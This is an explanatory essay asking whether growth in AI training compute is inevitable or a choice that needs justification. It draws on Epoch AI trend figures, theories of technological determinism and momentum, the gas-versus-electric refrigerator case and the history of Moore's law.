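# Is Growth in Computing Power Inevitable, or a Choice That Needs Its Own Justification?

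## Will computing power keep growing, and should it? Two separate questions

Developers of artificial intelligence train and run their systems on large numbers of specialized computer chips. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the field, estimates in *Trends in AI* (2026) that the amount of computation, or *compute*, used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold every year since 2020. Many forecasts and business plans take continued growth for granted. Critics reply that people decide on the growth and pay for it, so it needs its own justification. Defenders answer that competition, commercial incentives and past trends mean we should expect growth to continue, and some add that we should want it to.

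### What compute is

The word has several senses. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, uses it for the chips, software and infrastructure behind AI, and notes that others use it for a rate of calculation or for the chips alone. The two senses that matter most for the dispute are the amount of calculation done and the hardware capacity to do it.

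The usual unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, which is one step of arithmetic, such as a multiplication, on numbers that a computer stores as a string of digits plus an exponent. The European Commission's *Article 3*, the page of definitions in the EU's AI Act, extends the term to any mathematical operation or assignment involving such numbers. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, took about 5×10²⁶ operations. A machine performing a million billion operations per second would need roughly 16,000 years to do that many.

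In *training*, a developer adjusts a model's internal numbers until it predicts its data well. *Inference* is running the finished model to answer questions or do other work. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) lists three ways an AI company uses its compute: serving customers, researching stronger models, and researching how to make models safer. Hardware in use for one of these is unavailable for the others, so a forecast that compute will grow does not settle how the extra compute will be used.

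*Scaling* means improving AI systems by using more compute, more data and larger models. Developers have confidence in it because of *scaling laws*, which are measured relationships between a model's prediction error and its compute, data and size. These laws don't cover whether anyone will keep buying compute.

Growth in compute can be measured in several ways, and the rates differ. Training compute for leading language models grows about fivefold a year, but Epoch AI finds that the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows 2.5-fold a year, down from about sixfold in 2023. *Price-performance*, the number of operations a dollar of hardware buys, has risen 49 percent a year since 2023. Epoch AI also finds that the cost of training rises 3.5-fold a year. Multiplying 3.5 by 1.49 gives a little over five, which roughly matches the growth in training compute. These figures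 cover different periods, but the match suggests that the growth comes more from higher spending than from cheaper calculation, the kind of progress people associate with Moore's law (the regular doubling of transistors on a chip).

### A forecast and a decision

The *forecasting question* is whether computing power will keep growing, and evidence can settle it as far as anything can. The *decision question* is whether people should make it grow, and answering it requires reasons to act.

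Suppose a county planner predicts that a new data center will open outside town within two years, because the company has bought the land, the electric utility has agreed to supply power, and the council is friendly. The center opens on time. The prediction was correct, but that doesn't show that the county should have had the center. In the next county, another planner shows conclusively that a center would bring in far more than it costs and that the neighbors want it. Then the lender pulls out. That planner had good reasons for building the center, but they weren't enough to predict that it would be built.

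The answer to each question can affect the answer to the other. If the data center will be built whatever the county does, the county may do best to bargain over water and taxes. The forecast, in turn, depends on people's choices, since the first planner made it largely by guessing what the company, the utility and the council would decide. A forecast can even be *self-fulfilling*, because a utility that expects the data center may build the power line that makes it profitable. But an answer to one question is only one premise in an argument about the other, and that argument needs further premises.

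Some defenders of AI development treat the two questions separately. In *Reckoning with the future; and a singularity story*, a lecture by a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, Clark (2026) expects progress to continue because performance rises fairly predictably with compute and data and because companies are already spending hundreds of billions of dollars on facilities. Clark also grants that slowing down would probably be good if the world could coordinate it. In *The future of AI is already written*, an essay from the automation company Mechanize, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) argue first that full automation of work is inevitable and then, under a separate heading, that it is desirable. Prospect's *An AI-enabled world isn’t inevitable* (2025) argues that public debate mostly skips the second question because people see that an AI-filled future is possible, conclude that it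 is inevitable, and never ask whether they want it.

The phrase *default path* can mean what forecasters expect to happen or what society allows to happen unless someone gives a reason to depart from it, and the two are easy to confuse. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* defines "full speed" as the path of a lab with its usual allocation of compute and no regulation. This is a baseline for comparison and implies no approval. Treating it as the course that needs no defense adds a separate claim about who bears the *burden of proof*, the duty to supply reasons or lose the argument.

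### From past growth to adaptation

*Technological determinism* is the view that technology develops largely by its own logic and shapes society more than society shapes it. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) finds the view somewhat useful because it directs attention to hard physical limits and likely routes of progress, but objects that it underplays what individuals and institutions do. In popular argument, it often becomes the claim that once people start working on an innovation, nobody can stop it, as Eisikovits (2024) describes in *Is AI Dominance Inevitable?*. Critics of technology make deterministic claims too, such as "social media will destroy democracy", as boyd (2024) points out in *Resisting Deterministic Thinking*.

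Applied to compute, determinism produces an inference that critics attack:

1. Compute has grown.
2. So it will grow.
3. So nobody is answerable for its growth.
4. So only adaptation is left to discuss.

Few people assert all four lines together. More often a speaker asserts the beginning and behaves as if the end followed.

The opening line needs only a good record and a clear statement of which quantity the record measures. Epoch AI's figures supply both.

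Past growth implies future growth only if whatever caused it persists for as long as the forecast runs. Some of the causes have visible limits. Epoch AI attributes about a third of the scaling since 2018 to longer training runs, and calculates that runs beyond about nine months stop making economic sense, a limit that leading developers would reach around 2027. Anthropic and OpenAI have also grown by taking a larger share of the world's AI chips, and a share cannot rise forever. Once it levels off, Epoch AI argues, the top labs can keep their pace only if the whole buildout accelerates. Capital spending on AI is already close to $1 trillion a year. Growth may still continue, since developers can use more chips in place of longer runs, and Epoch AI itself expects the main trends to continue through 2030. But the forecast depends on conditions, and careful forecasters state them. Anthropic's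 chief executive, Dario Amodei, does so in *Policy on the AI Exponential* when he writes of what follows "if these scaling laws continue".

The inference from "it will grow" to "nobody is answerable" is the weakest of the four, because people are still responsible for what they predictably do. An insurer can predict roughly how many drivers will speed next year, but each of those drivers can still be fined. The inference would be valid if compute grew whatever anyone chose, but a forecast of its growth is largely a forecast of choices by identifiable people. Someone had to approve Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure, for example, which Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts at almost $10 billion for July through September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. *The Means of Prediction and the Production Function of AI* (2026) describes AI's progress in general as "not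 fate but rather a product of human choices", and argues that the people it affects should have a say in it.

A subtler version of the argument is that no company is to blame for going ahead, because no single company would change anything by holding back. This assumes that someone who cannot alter an outcome bears no responsibility for contributing to it, which most people reject in cases such as ten factories poisoning one river.

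We can forecast growth and still hold people accountable for it. In *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023) expected AI systems to act with less and less human direction, citing profit, military advantage, scientific prestige and weak regulation. They considered the objection that talk of inevitability excuses developers and removes any reason to regulate. They answered that a person can campaign to ban a use of AI while studying how to limit the damage if the campaign fails.

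Even if nobody were answerable for the growth of computing power, it would not follow that "only adaptation is left." Nobody is to blame for a river's floods, yet engineers build levees and sometimes move the river. The conclusion holds only if no one can change the pace, amount, location or terms of growth. Amodei, who thinks immensely powerful AI may be a year or two away, nonetheless proposes compulsory outside testing for models above a compute threshold and a government power to block the dangerous ones. That goes well beyond adaptation, though it bears on models more than on the quantity of compute. Eisikovits gives the example of the smartphone, which Americans had come to see as a fact of life until school districts began banning it. The example is modest, because the phones disappeared only from classrooms.

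The best evidence that the inference influences lawmakers is Leach's *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a study of six US Senate hearings held in 2023 and 2024 with 21 witnesses. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the subcommittee, said that a proposed pause in AI development was not going to happen. Leach interprets this as belief in inevitability ruling out a policy before anyone had examined it. That interpretation is plausible but goes a little beyond the transcript. Blumenthal's stated reason was that the industry was in a gold rush with hardly any law enforcement. This is a claim about incentives, and it could equally support more enforcement.

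### Three strengths of inevitability claim

An *inevitability claim* holds that a technology will arrive whatever particular people, firms or governments decide. Such claims come in three strengths. The *eventual* claim is that the technology is bound to arrive at some time. The *near-term* claim is that it is bound to arrive soon, in roughly its currently expected form. The *replaceability* claim is that it is bound to arrive whatever any one actor does, because others would step in. Obsolete, a newsletter on AI, describes the usual answer to worries about building dangerous systems as a mix of two claims, that the technology is too useful not to build and that if we don't build it, someone else will.

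One paragraph of Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology* contains all three. He writes that powerful AI was "probably inevitable the instant humanity invented the transistor" (eventual) and that stopping or even substantially slowing it is untenable (near-term). He argues that if one company does not build it, others will do so nearly as fast, and that if every company in the democracies stopped, authoritarian states would carry on (replaceability, first for a firm and then for a bloc). In the next paragraph, he describes a way to slow development slightly, in which democracies deny chips to autocracies and use the time gained to build AI more carefully. This implies that the pace depends at least somewhat on decisions.

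Evidence for one version of the inevitability claim does not carry over to stronger or weaker versions. For example, if powerful AI became inevitable eventually once engineers built the first transistor in 1947, that still allowed for a wait of more than seventy years. Eventual inevitability therefore gives no reason to expect, or to build, any particular data center this year.

Barnett and colleagues rest much of their case on simultaneous invention. In 1886, Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the same process for smelting aluminum. This is good evidence that inventors are replaceable, since the world would still have had cheap aluminum without Hall. But the example concerns who makes a discovery first, while compute grows mostly because people buy more of something they already know how to make. From Héroult's success we can infer that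 smelters were coming, but not how many the world would build or how quickly. Barnett and colleagues also allow that bans can delay a technology, so even if their argument succeeds, it does not prove the near-term claim.

The main evidence for near-term growth is the money already committed and the construction already under way. Epoch AI finds that the very largest data centers take about two years to build, so work on much of what will open by the end of 2028 must already be under way. This makes a short forecast fairly safe, but it does not show that other companies would build the capacity if the current builders stopped. Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion site to hold more than twice the capacity of today's largest data center by January 2028. If Meta abandoned the site, rivals might use the chips and power instead, or they might not, and Meta's construction schedule is not evidence either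 way.

Even if each participant is replaceable, all of them acting together might still be able to change the outcome. A traffic jam would remain if any one driver had stayed home, but not if all of them had. Clark relies on this difference when regretting, in the lecture, the absence of a coordinated slowdown.

Keeping the strengths apart also partly resolves a contradiction that Leach finds in the Senate hearings, where industry witnesses treated AI as unstoppable and also as so fragile that regulation might stall it. The two claims are consistent if AI is bound to arrive somewhere and an American lead in it is easy to lose. But the witnesses could not consistently use the first claim to prove that American rules are futile and the second to prove that they are harmful.

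Any of the three can be certain or only probable. Fisher and Severini (*Making AI Inevitable*, 2025) distinguish a "strong" view, that AI will inevitably transform society, from a "weak" one, that it probably will if present trends hold and the technology proves feasible. They add that believing a transformation is coming creates pressure to get there first, which is one way an inevitability claim can help make itself true.

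### Why growth might need no separate justification

One can reject the deterministic arguments above and still hold that growth in compute needs no justification of its own. Nobody decided that training compute should grow fivefold a year. A cloud company ordered chips because customers were paying for them, a lab rented the chips, a bank lent at interest, a landowner sold land, and a county issued a permit. Each had a reason and was legally allowed to act on it, and the growth rate is the combined result of these decisions. Nobody asks a country to justify its total number of restaurants, and if every decision behind the growth in compute is justified, it is hard to see what a justification of the total would add.

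Another argument is what Amodei calls the Hayekian point, after the economist Friedrich Hayek, that regulators often lack the information to settle complicated economic tradeoffs. To set the right amount of compute for 2030, a committee would have to know the value of uses no one has tried yet. Investors do not know it either, but they are betting their own money and can change course when a bet goes wrong.

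This is a serious position. On this view, whether computing power should grow is settled by thousands of smaller decisions, each with a person responsible for it. Someone who holds this view therefore can't also say that nobody is answerable.

How far this argument applies depends on who is harmed. Prospect lists carbon emissions, strain on the electricity supply and lost jobs, and adds that companies keep secret the figures needed to weigh them. If each new data center slightly raises the power bills of people who had no part in the deal, many well-reasoned decisions can together do harm that none of the deciders had to take into account. The decisions are also partly public, because officials can refuse permits. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, argues that Americans are subsidizing the buildout as well. A defender of the argument can reply that the remedy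 is to charge for the harm, or to change the particular subsidy or permit, without setting a target for total computing power.

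## Whether machines make history: the scholarly dispute, 1954–2015

Smith (1994), in *Does Technology Drive History?*, traces the modern debate over technological determinism to Karl Marx's remark that the hand-mill produces feudal lords and the steam-mill industrial capitalists. Chandler (1995) describes an extreme form of determinism, in which technology determines the whole shape of a society and human arrangements are secondary. Marx's readers still disagree about whether he held this view.

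The dispute over computing power is mostly about one half of determinism, the claim that technology develops along its own path.

### The case for autonomous technology

The French sociologist Jacques Ellul made the boldest case for such a path in *La Technique* (1954), published in English ten years later as *The Technological Society*. By "technique" Ellul meant every method that people have rationally worked out for the sake of efficiency, including accounting, advertising and police work as well as machines. He argued that once people can measure which method is most efficient, nobody really chooses it, because anyone who picks a less efficient one loses to someone who didn't. In his view, technique also grows without a director, through small improvements by thousands of people, none of whom decides the total. The defense of compute growth as the sum of many separate decisions is similar,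 but Ellul found the picture bleak.

One weakness is that "most efficient" is undefined until someone chooses what to measure. A truck may deliver faster than a train but use more fuel, so a person still has to decide which matters more. In the foreword to the American edition, Ellul also made his prediction conditional on people giving up their responsibility for values, so the book is more a warning than a statement of a historical law.

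Lewis Mumford, an American historian and critic, shared the alarm but thought technology could develop in more than one direction. In *Authoritarian and Democratic Technics* (1964), he argued that two kinds of technology have existed side by side since the first large states. Centralized systems are powerful but unstable, while small-scale tools controlled by their users are weaker but last longer. People accept the centralized kind in return for a share of the abundance it produces, a deal Mumford called a "magnificent bribe". Because people can refuse a bribe, Mumford counts only partly as a believer in autonomous technology.

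The economist Robert Heilbroner (1967), in *Do Machines Make History?*, put the argument in a form that evidence could support or undermine. He proposed that productive technology advances along a single main road. A society cannot reach the steam-mill without passing through the hand-mill, or nuclear power without first mastering electricity. He offered three pieces of evidence:

1. Simultaneous invention is common, which suggests that inventors are working along a shared frontier.
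2. Technology rarely leaps. Nobody was experimenting with electricity in 1500 or trying to extract power from the atom in 1700.
3. Scientists can say roughly what will be technically possible in 25 or even 50 years, though they can't give a timetable.

Heilbroner argued that we should expect this order because inventors can use only what people already know, and manufacturers can build only what their materials, skills and capital allow. Hero of Alexandria made a small steam-driven device in antiquity, but a useful steam engine needed large, accurately cast and finished iron cylinders, and James Watt and Matthew Boulton struggled to make the piston fit. Many industries also have to change together before a new machine becomes a technology, and that takes a large stock of capital, which societies build up slowly.

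The argument about prerequisites convincingly shows that some inventions had to come before others, as ironworking had to come before the steam engine. It doesn't show that every pair of inventions has a fixed order, or that all societies must choose the same next step. *No True Scotland*, an essay that collects surprising technological differences among premodern societies, concludes that there were more workable paths than people assume. It also takes seriously the objection that premodern cases may tell us little about modern industry.

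Heilbroner himself conceded that some societies put much more effort into invention than others, and that rewards and public policy influence where that effort goes. The French and then the English introduced interchangeable parts, but the system failed to catch on in either country for lack of government interest or market demand. It succeeded in the United States, where the government backed it and labor was expensive. He adopted the philosopher William James's phrase "soft determinism" for the influence of machines on social relations, by which he meant that technology strongly affects how people organize production but is not the only cause.

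Heilbroner's most useful suggestion was that determinism is a problem of a particular period. Under capitalism, markets largely decide which inventions spread, and the prevailing belief in leaving markets alone held back political control. Technical change therefore feels like an outside force to the people living through it. He expected this to last until the public had far more control over technology than it did in 1967. On this account, technology's apparent momentum comes partly from institutions that can change.

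### Sleepwalking, and the refrigerator that lost

The political theorist Langdon Winner argued that people often fail to steer technology because they don't pay attention to it. In *The Whale and the Reactor* (1986), he called this condition *technological somnambulism*, meaning that people "willingly sleepwalk" while technology rearranges their lives, as quoted in boundary 2 online. According to the course notes *Langdon Winner, Technologies as Forms of Life*, he thought determinism was too sweeping. He also thought it was too passive, because it ignores real choices that come up along the way and implies that people should just adapt.

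By contrast, Ethics Unwrapped's *technological somnambulism* describes an Amish community that put a single telephone in a central place for emergencies. The Amish have also been among the fastest to adopt solar power, which suits their values. They chose among technologies that others had already developed, so the example shows control over adoption rather than invention. But the question about computing power is mostly about adoption.

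Winner's account explains how people can be responsible for an outcome that nobody decided on. It is less useful for explaining cases where people know what they are doing and go ahead because they fear a competitor.

In the 1980s a group of sociologists and historians attacked determinism more directly. Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker argued that engineers, buyers, firms and other groups understand a new device in different ways, and that a design becomes standard when one group's understanding prevails. A historian therefore can't explain why a machine succeeded just by saying it worked better, because the groups also disagreed about what "better" meant. This approach is called *constructivism*. *Critical Constructivism*, an essay in the journal Logos, credits constructivism's focus on actors with freeing the study of technology from supposed technical imperatives.

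The historian Ruth Schwartz Cowan describes a well-known case in *More Work for Mother* (1983). American households in the 1920s could buy two kinds of mechanical refrigerator. Both cool food by evaporating a liquid, which draws heat out of the cabinet, and then turn the vapor back into liquid. A *compression* refrigerator does this with an electric motor and a pump, which hum. An *absorption* refrigerator needs only a source of heat, such as a gas flame, and has almost no moving parts.

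In 1923 General Electric asked one of its engineers, Alexander Stevenson, to study the refrigerator business. In *The Refrigerator Revolution*, Hertzmann (2016) reads his report of more than 500 pages as a plan for dominating the market. About a hundred companies were then developing or making mechanical refrigerators. Hertzmann counts 71 compression designs and 22 absorption designs, and notes that electric utilities sold almost all the brands. General Electric brought out a reliable compression model in 1927, and compression designs prevailed over absorption.

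Cowan concluded that the electric refrigerator won because the firms behind it were larger, richer and more aggressive than the makers of gas models. She counted the gas refrigerator among the "failed machines", her term for devices that people abandoned even though they worked. In a comment under Boing Boing's *How the refrigerator got its hum* (2012), she described the full-size gas models of the 1930s as "terrific machines". She thought other household devices, including the central vacuum cleaner, had similar histories. According to a passage reproduced in Improbable Research's *To fail by looking at all ‘failed’ technology as failure* (2012), the central vacuum cleaner lost to the noisier portable kind partly because of door-to-door salesmen.

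The gas refrigerator had drawbacks, however. Hertzmann reports that nobody could repair the Electrolux absorption model in the customer's home. Boing Boing's readers added that absorption models cool down slowly after someone leaves the door open, and that power lines reached many places that gas pipes did not. The count of designs also weakens Cowan's case a little, since most manufacturers had picked compression before General Electric's successful model appeared. But a consumer column in The Spectator (1959) was still comparing the two types for British buyers more than thirty years later, which suggests that neither was plainly better. The column rated compression as more efficient in very hot weather and noted that absorption models could run on gas, electricity or oil.

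Either design was technically workable, and money and sales networks probably did much to decide between them. But both were mechanical refrigerators, and the case gives no reason to think that Americans would have kept their iceboxes if General Electric had stayed out of the business. Applied to computing, the case suggests that the type of chip and the owners could have been different. A critic who wants to show that the total amount of computing power could have been much smaller needs other evidence.

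### What would count as determinism

By 1990 writers were using "determinism" for so many views that the political scientist Bruce Bimber proposed a strict test. To pass, a theory must be *deterministic*, meaning that the past and the laws of nature allow only one future, whatever people want. It must also be *technological*, meaning that machines themselves are essential to producing that future. Bimber called theories of this kind "nomological", from the Greek word for law.

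Bimber separated them from two looser views that often go by the same name. In "normative" accounts, technology dominates because a society has put efficiency above its other values. Ellul's theory is largely of this type. In "unintended consequences" accounts, technology has effects that nobody foresaw or controls. Neither view meets Bimber's test for determinism, because a society can change its values and an unforeseen effect may have been avoidable. He concluded that Marx's theory also fails, because he read it as treating human needs and the human drive to accumulate as the driving force.

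Hardly any claim about computing power would meet the standard of strict determinism, since forecasts of its growth are largely forecasts of what people will choose. That is enough to reject the strict view, but a process can depend on choices at every point and still be very hard to stop.

The historian Thomas Hughes, who studied the growth of electric power systems, argued that a technological system is easy to influence when it is young. As it grows, it takes in factories, trained engineers, lenders, regulators and university departments, and these people and institutions then have reasons to keep it going. Hughes called the result *technological momentum*. On this view, constructivists are mostly right about young systems, while determinists are closer to the truth about old ones.

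His early example was the German chemical industry. Before and during the First World War, its engineers learned to make ammonia from nitrogen and hydrogen at very high pressure. After the war they had too little use for their skills and equipment, so they turned to making gasoline from coal. The project lost money, and in 1933 IG Farben, the company running it, got the new Nazi government to guarantee a market for the fuel. Nobody had planned this in 1913. Managers could have written off the investment at each stage, but doing so kept getting more expensive.

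Momentum is easier to test than determinism because it is a matter of degree. One can ask how much money is committed, how many careers depend on the system and how long its equipment lasts. The concept also gives a reason to make decisions early. It is limited as a forecasting tool because it explains why a system is likely to continue but not how fast it will grow, and systems with a great deal of momentum sometimes lose it. Hughes thought a large enough shock, such as the oil crisis of the 1970s, could push a system off course.

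Part of the disagreement may come from how historians work. In a 1988 literature review, the historian Thomas Misa found that scholars who take a large-scale view give machines a causal role in history, while those who study events up close do not. Business historians tended to emphasize technology's power to shape companies, while labor historians, who described workers limiting the effects of new machines or rejecting them, tended not to.

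The refrigerator fits the pattern, since a historian reading General Electric's files finds people making decisions, while one comparing kitchens around the world in 1900 and 2000 finds that mechanical refrigeration spread nearly everywhere. Misa's finding is about historians, so it doesn't show which scale gives the truer account. Large-scale histories may leave out the choices for lack of space, or the choices may cancel out over a long enough period, as individual car trips do in traffic statistics. The historian Paul Ceruzzi later argued that determinism deserves a more sympathetic hearing in the case of Moore's law.

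### The completion conjecture and the order of inventions

In *The Future of Humanity*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009) considers the whole future of civilization. His *technological completion conjecture* holds that if "scientific and technological development efforts do not effectively cease", then humanity will obtain "all important basic capabilities that could be obtained through some possible technology". He compares research effort to sand poured into a large box, which represents the space of capabilities. How someone pours the sand determines where the piles rise first, but if the pouring continues, the box fills.

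Bostrom names two ways the conjecture could be false. Some capability might be physically possible yet too difficult to develop with any amount of effort, or people might never develop one that they could have. Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, adds that a finite civilization can't build every possible machine, but he regards this as a minor objection because the conjecture concerns significant capabilities. He describes the conjecture as denying very long-run *path dependence*, the lasting influence of early choices on later ones.

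The conjecture implies very little about any particular decade, although it is sometimes taken to mean that resistance is useless. It sets no dates, so a given technology may arrive in ten years or ten thousand, and Bostrom allows that funding one line of research can bring its results sooner. It also leaves the order open wherever one technology doesn't require another. Sandberg sees no strong reason why vaccines had to come after long sea voyages, and thinks the opposite order could have prevented the epidemics that European ships carried to the Americas.

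The conjecture also leaves open how much people use what they can build, and Bostrom notes that a capability may go unused. A civilization that knows how to build a city-sized data center has that capability whether it builds a hundred or none. So the conjecture could be true even if computing capacity stayed flat for a century.

People who accept the conjecture can still try to influence the order in which technologies arrive, which affects how much harm results. They can delay a dangerous technology until its safeguards exist, or develop the safeguards sooner. Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) had already named this policy *differential technological development*. In biotechnology, for example, it would mean promoting vaccines, drugs and sensors while holding back biological weapons. The case for it is that a perfect ban on a profitable technology is probably impossible, and for some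 technologies a single breach could be fatal. Governments and funders can still influence how fast each technology arrives, so on this view they should try to get the protective ones first.

In his 2002 paper, Bostrom applied his pessimism about bans at least to technologies that "do not rely on rare materials or large manufacturing plants". Advanced chips come from some of the largest manufacturing plants in the world. The general argument that bans get evaded was not made with chip factories in mind, though that doesn't show that a limit on computing power would work.

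Differential development can support arguments for more chips or for fewer, depending on whether one thinks AI will mostly protect people or mostly endanger them. In the same passage, Bostrom recommended developing superintelligence early, arguing that its dangers would have to be faced eventually and that it could reduce other risks. He also listed information technology among the fields worth pursuing vigorously.

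People may not know which technologies are dangerous until they have them, which makes it hard to choose what order to develop them in. *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* models inventions as draws from an urn and assumes that nobody knows how risky one is before drawing it. That assumption is true only some of the time; if it were always true, there would be no basis for choosing an order. People foresaw bombing before they had useful airplanes, and anyone can tell in advance that a vaccine is safer to spread than a virus.

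### Competition as the mechanism

The completion conjecture does not explain why technological development continues. In a shorter essay, also called *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom points to rivalry between countries. When one country adopted policies that stopped growth, others kept developing and eventually became strong enough to invade it or force it to reform.

In 2015 the political scientist Allan Dafoe built a theory on this idea in *On Technological Determinism*, writing for a field that had largely dismissed determinism. To see how scholars used the term, he reviewed 60 works, the 20 that Google Scholar ranked highest for "technological determinism" in each of the journals *Science, Technology & Human Values*, *Social Studies of Science* and *Technology and Culture*. He concluded that the term had become mainly a label critics used to dismiss other people's claims. The sample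 is a fair guide to prominent work in that field, but it can't show that the dismissed claims were wrong, and it would miss economists or military historians who make similar claims in other words.

Dafoe proposed treating determinism as a family of claims about how far technology develops independently of people's intentions and how strongly it shapes society. A claim can be strong on one point and weak on the other. He also argued that constructivists and determinists can both be right within limits, especially of scale. This argument turns Misa's observation about historians into a hypothesis about history itself.

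He then offered a cause, which he called *military-economic adaptationism*. Economic and military competition restrict the paths that societies and their technologies can take. The logic resembles natural selection and needs three conditions:

1. Competitors differ in the technologies and institutions they use.
2. Those differences affect who wins wars or markets.
3. The winners' methods spread, because winners expand or because losers copy them.

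Suppose ten companies carry cargo on the same sea route in sailing ships, and two of them buy steamships. If steam delivers faster at the same price, customers move to those two. Some of the others buy steamships and the rest close. Twenty years later every ship on the route burns coal, though none of the owners set out to get rid of sailing ships. A company with a legal monopoly on the route could have kept its sailing ships for as long as it liked.

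Where the three conditions hold, whatever helps competitors win should accumulate over time, while features that don't affect who wins, such as a steamship's color, can vary freely. The trend should be clearest over long periods and across many competitors, and faint in any one place over a few years, which is the pattern Misa found. An isolated country or a protected company can depart from the trend until the protection ends.

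Competition can also work through *vicarious selection*, in which actors foresee that they would lose to competitors and change beforehand. A shipowner who reads about steam in the newspaper may order a steamship before losing any customers. This makes the mechanism much faster, since nobody has to wait for bankruptcies or defeats. The mechanism would also have to work this way among modern states, which seldom disappear through conquest.

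But vicarious selection works through beliefs, which can be mistaken. If every shipowner wrongly expects customers to demand steam, all ten may buy steamships that none of them needed, and the result will look just like successful adaptation. Technology and Society's *Is the AI “Revolution” the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (2026) opens with a related point from the historians Gabrielle Hecht and Michael Thad Allen, that even if technology does not drive history, influential people's belief that it does has real consequences.

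The theory's advantage is that it makes inevitability depend on something observable, the strength of competition. We can judge this by how many rivals there are, how thin their profits are, how quickly customers leave a company that falls behind, and how often states fight. Where competition is mild, the theory predicts that people have room to choose. They may also be able to make it milder through treaties, regulation or mergers. The extreme case is what Bostrom calls a *singleton*, a world with one decision-maker at the highest level and so no outside competitor, though he warns that this might increase some risks.

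Competitors find it hard to reduce competition, since whoever holds back alone may lose. The race argument about AI rests on this difficulty, but it is much weaker against joint restraint.

The theory could also become circular. If "competitive" just means whatever survived, no evidence could count against it. To test the theory, one has to say beforehand which features should win, and the refrigerator shows how difficult that is. About a hundred companies were competing, so the pressure was strong, but if Cowan is right, it rewarded large sales forces and ample funds at least as much as good machines. Competition selects a combination of company, product and customers, so a technology may survive for reasons other than its own merits.

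For computing power, the second condition is the doubtful one. Competition favors larger computers only if an extra dollar spent on computing gains a company more than a dollar spent on better methods, data or salespeople. Where it doesn't, fierce competition would push companies to buy fewer chips. Even when competitors have to keep up, they may all end up worse off, as when ten shipowners burn more coal to carry the same cargo. So even if this mechanism supports a forecast of growth, it doesn't show that the growth is desirable.

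Large orders for chips are weak evidence that companies have no choice, because an order shows only what the buyer expected. Better evidence would come from a company that bought much less computing power than its rivals. If it quickly lost its customers, companies were under real pressure to keep buying.

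## Moore's law as forecast and as industry target, 1965–2015

The chip industry has left an unusually good record of what companies expected and what they then built. Moore's law, the doubling rule that Gordon Moore proposed in 1965 while directing research at Fairchild Semiconductor, is central to that record. Moore co-founded Intel three years later. Some writers cite the law as proof that computing power grows whatever people decide, while others treat it as the standard case of a self-fulfilling forecast.

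### The cheapest chip of 1975

A chip, or *integrated circuit*, is a piece of silicon carrying many electronic components, such as transistors, connected during manufacture. In 1965 many customers still preferred to buy separate transistors and design their own circuits. *Electronics* magazine asked Moore to predict the industry's next ten years. Moore (1995) recalled in *Lithography and the Future of Moore's Law* that he did not expect his prediction to be very precise and mostly wanted to convey that chips had a future.

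Moore's argument in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (1965) was about cost. The silicon and the package cost about the same however many components a chip holds, so adding components spreads that cost over more of them. But a single flaw can ruin a whole chip, and each added component raises the chance that the chip won't work. Past some point, the rejects cost more than the extra components save, so a graph of cost per component against the number of components is U-shaped.

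Some invented prices show how this works. Suppose every chip costs $10 to make:

- With 10 components, 90 percent of the chips work, and each working component costs about $1.11.
- With 50 components, 60 percent work, and the cost is 33 cents.
- With 200 components, only 10 percent work, and the cost rises to 50 cents.

A manufacturer should build the 50-component chip. If engineers then improve the process until 60 percent of the 200-component chips work, those chips' cost per component drops to about 8 cents, and the bottom of the U-shaped cost curve moves to a larger chip.

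Moore estimated that in 1965 the cost per component was lowest on chips with about 50 components. He expected that number to reach 1,000 by 1970, at a tenth of the cost per component. He then plotted the number of components on the most economical chips since 1959, starting with a single transistor. According to the Computer History Museum's *1965*, he had five data points. The number had roughly doubled each year, so he extended the line to 1975. Sixteen doublings from one component give 65,536, which he rounded to 65,000.

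He also checked the physics and found no barrier. Existing methods could already fit a quarter of a million components on a square inch, and he thought better yields would take only engineering effort. Then, under the heading "Day of Reckoning", he asked "under what circumstances we should do it". He answered that such chips should be built where they minimized the total cost of a system, and he acknowledged that several smaller chips wired together might be cheaper. The article that launched Moore's law therefore treated whether a chip was worth building as a separate question from whether engineers could build it.

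Moore's forecast was too high by a factor of two, which is very good for a prediction of thousandfold growth. The Los Angeles Times' *Better, Cheaper Chips* counts nine doublings in the decade instead of ten, which gives about 32,000 components, the figure Moore later used for the most complex chip of 1975. The researcher Ilkka Tuomi, in *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law*, nevertheless calls the prediction wrong, and one of his reasons is good. Moore had predicted the number of components on the chip with the lowest cost per component, but the chip he used as evidence was an unusual memory device that Intel soon stopped making. Intel's 8080 processor, from about the same time, had only 4,500 transistors. Moore's number was close for the largest chip, but the most economical chip was probably smaller than he forecast.

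### The revision of 1975

Ten years after his 1965 article, Moore (1975) divided the growth in components per chip into three parts in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*. The largest chips had about 20 times the area of the first transistor, and finer lines allowed about 32 times as many components in the same area. Together, these explained a 640-fold increase, but the total was about 64,000-fold. He credited the remaining factor of 100 to "circuit and device cleverness", which included better ways of insulating components from each other so that less silicon went unused.

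Engineers had nearly exhausted that third source. The most complex chip of 1975 was a *charge-coupled device*, or CCD, a memory whose storage cells sit side by side with almost no gaps. Moore thought cleverer packing could contribute at most another factor of four. He therefore predicted that the doubling time would lengthen from one year to about two by the end of the decade.

In 1995, Moore explained why he had expected the slowdown to take five years if the gaps were already full. He knew that Intel was almost ready to announce a CCD memory with four times the capacity and was working on another four times larger than that. He assumed these would keep the industry growing at the old rate for a while. Then engineers found that the materials in chip packages emit alpha particles, which can erase a stored bit, and that CCDs were especially sensitive to them. Intel never sold the new memories,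 and growth slowed immediately.

Moore said he should have trusted his own calculation. The two remaining sources had multiplied complexity 640-fold in 16 years, doubling it about every 21 months, and the industry stayed close to that rate for the next two decades. His inside knowledge had made the forecast worse, because he knew what Intel planned to sell but couldn't foresee that it would fail.

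About two-fifths of the doublings up to 1975 came from a source that was running out, although the growth looked like one steady process. Anyone who extended the trend without separating its causes would have expected about 30 times too many components by 1985.

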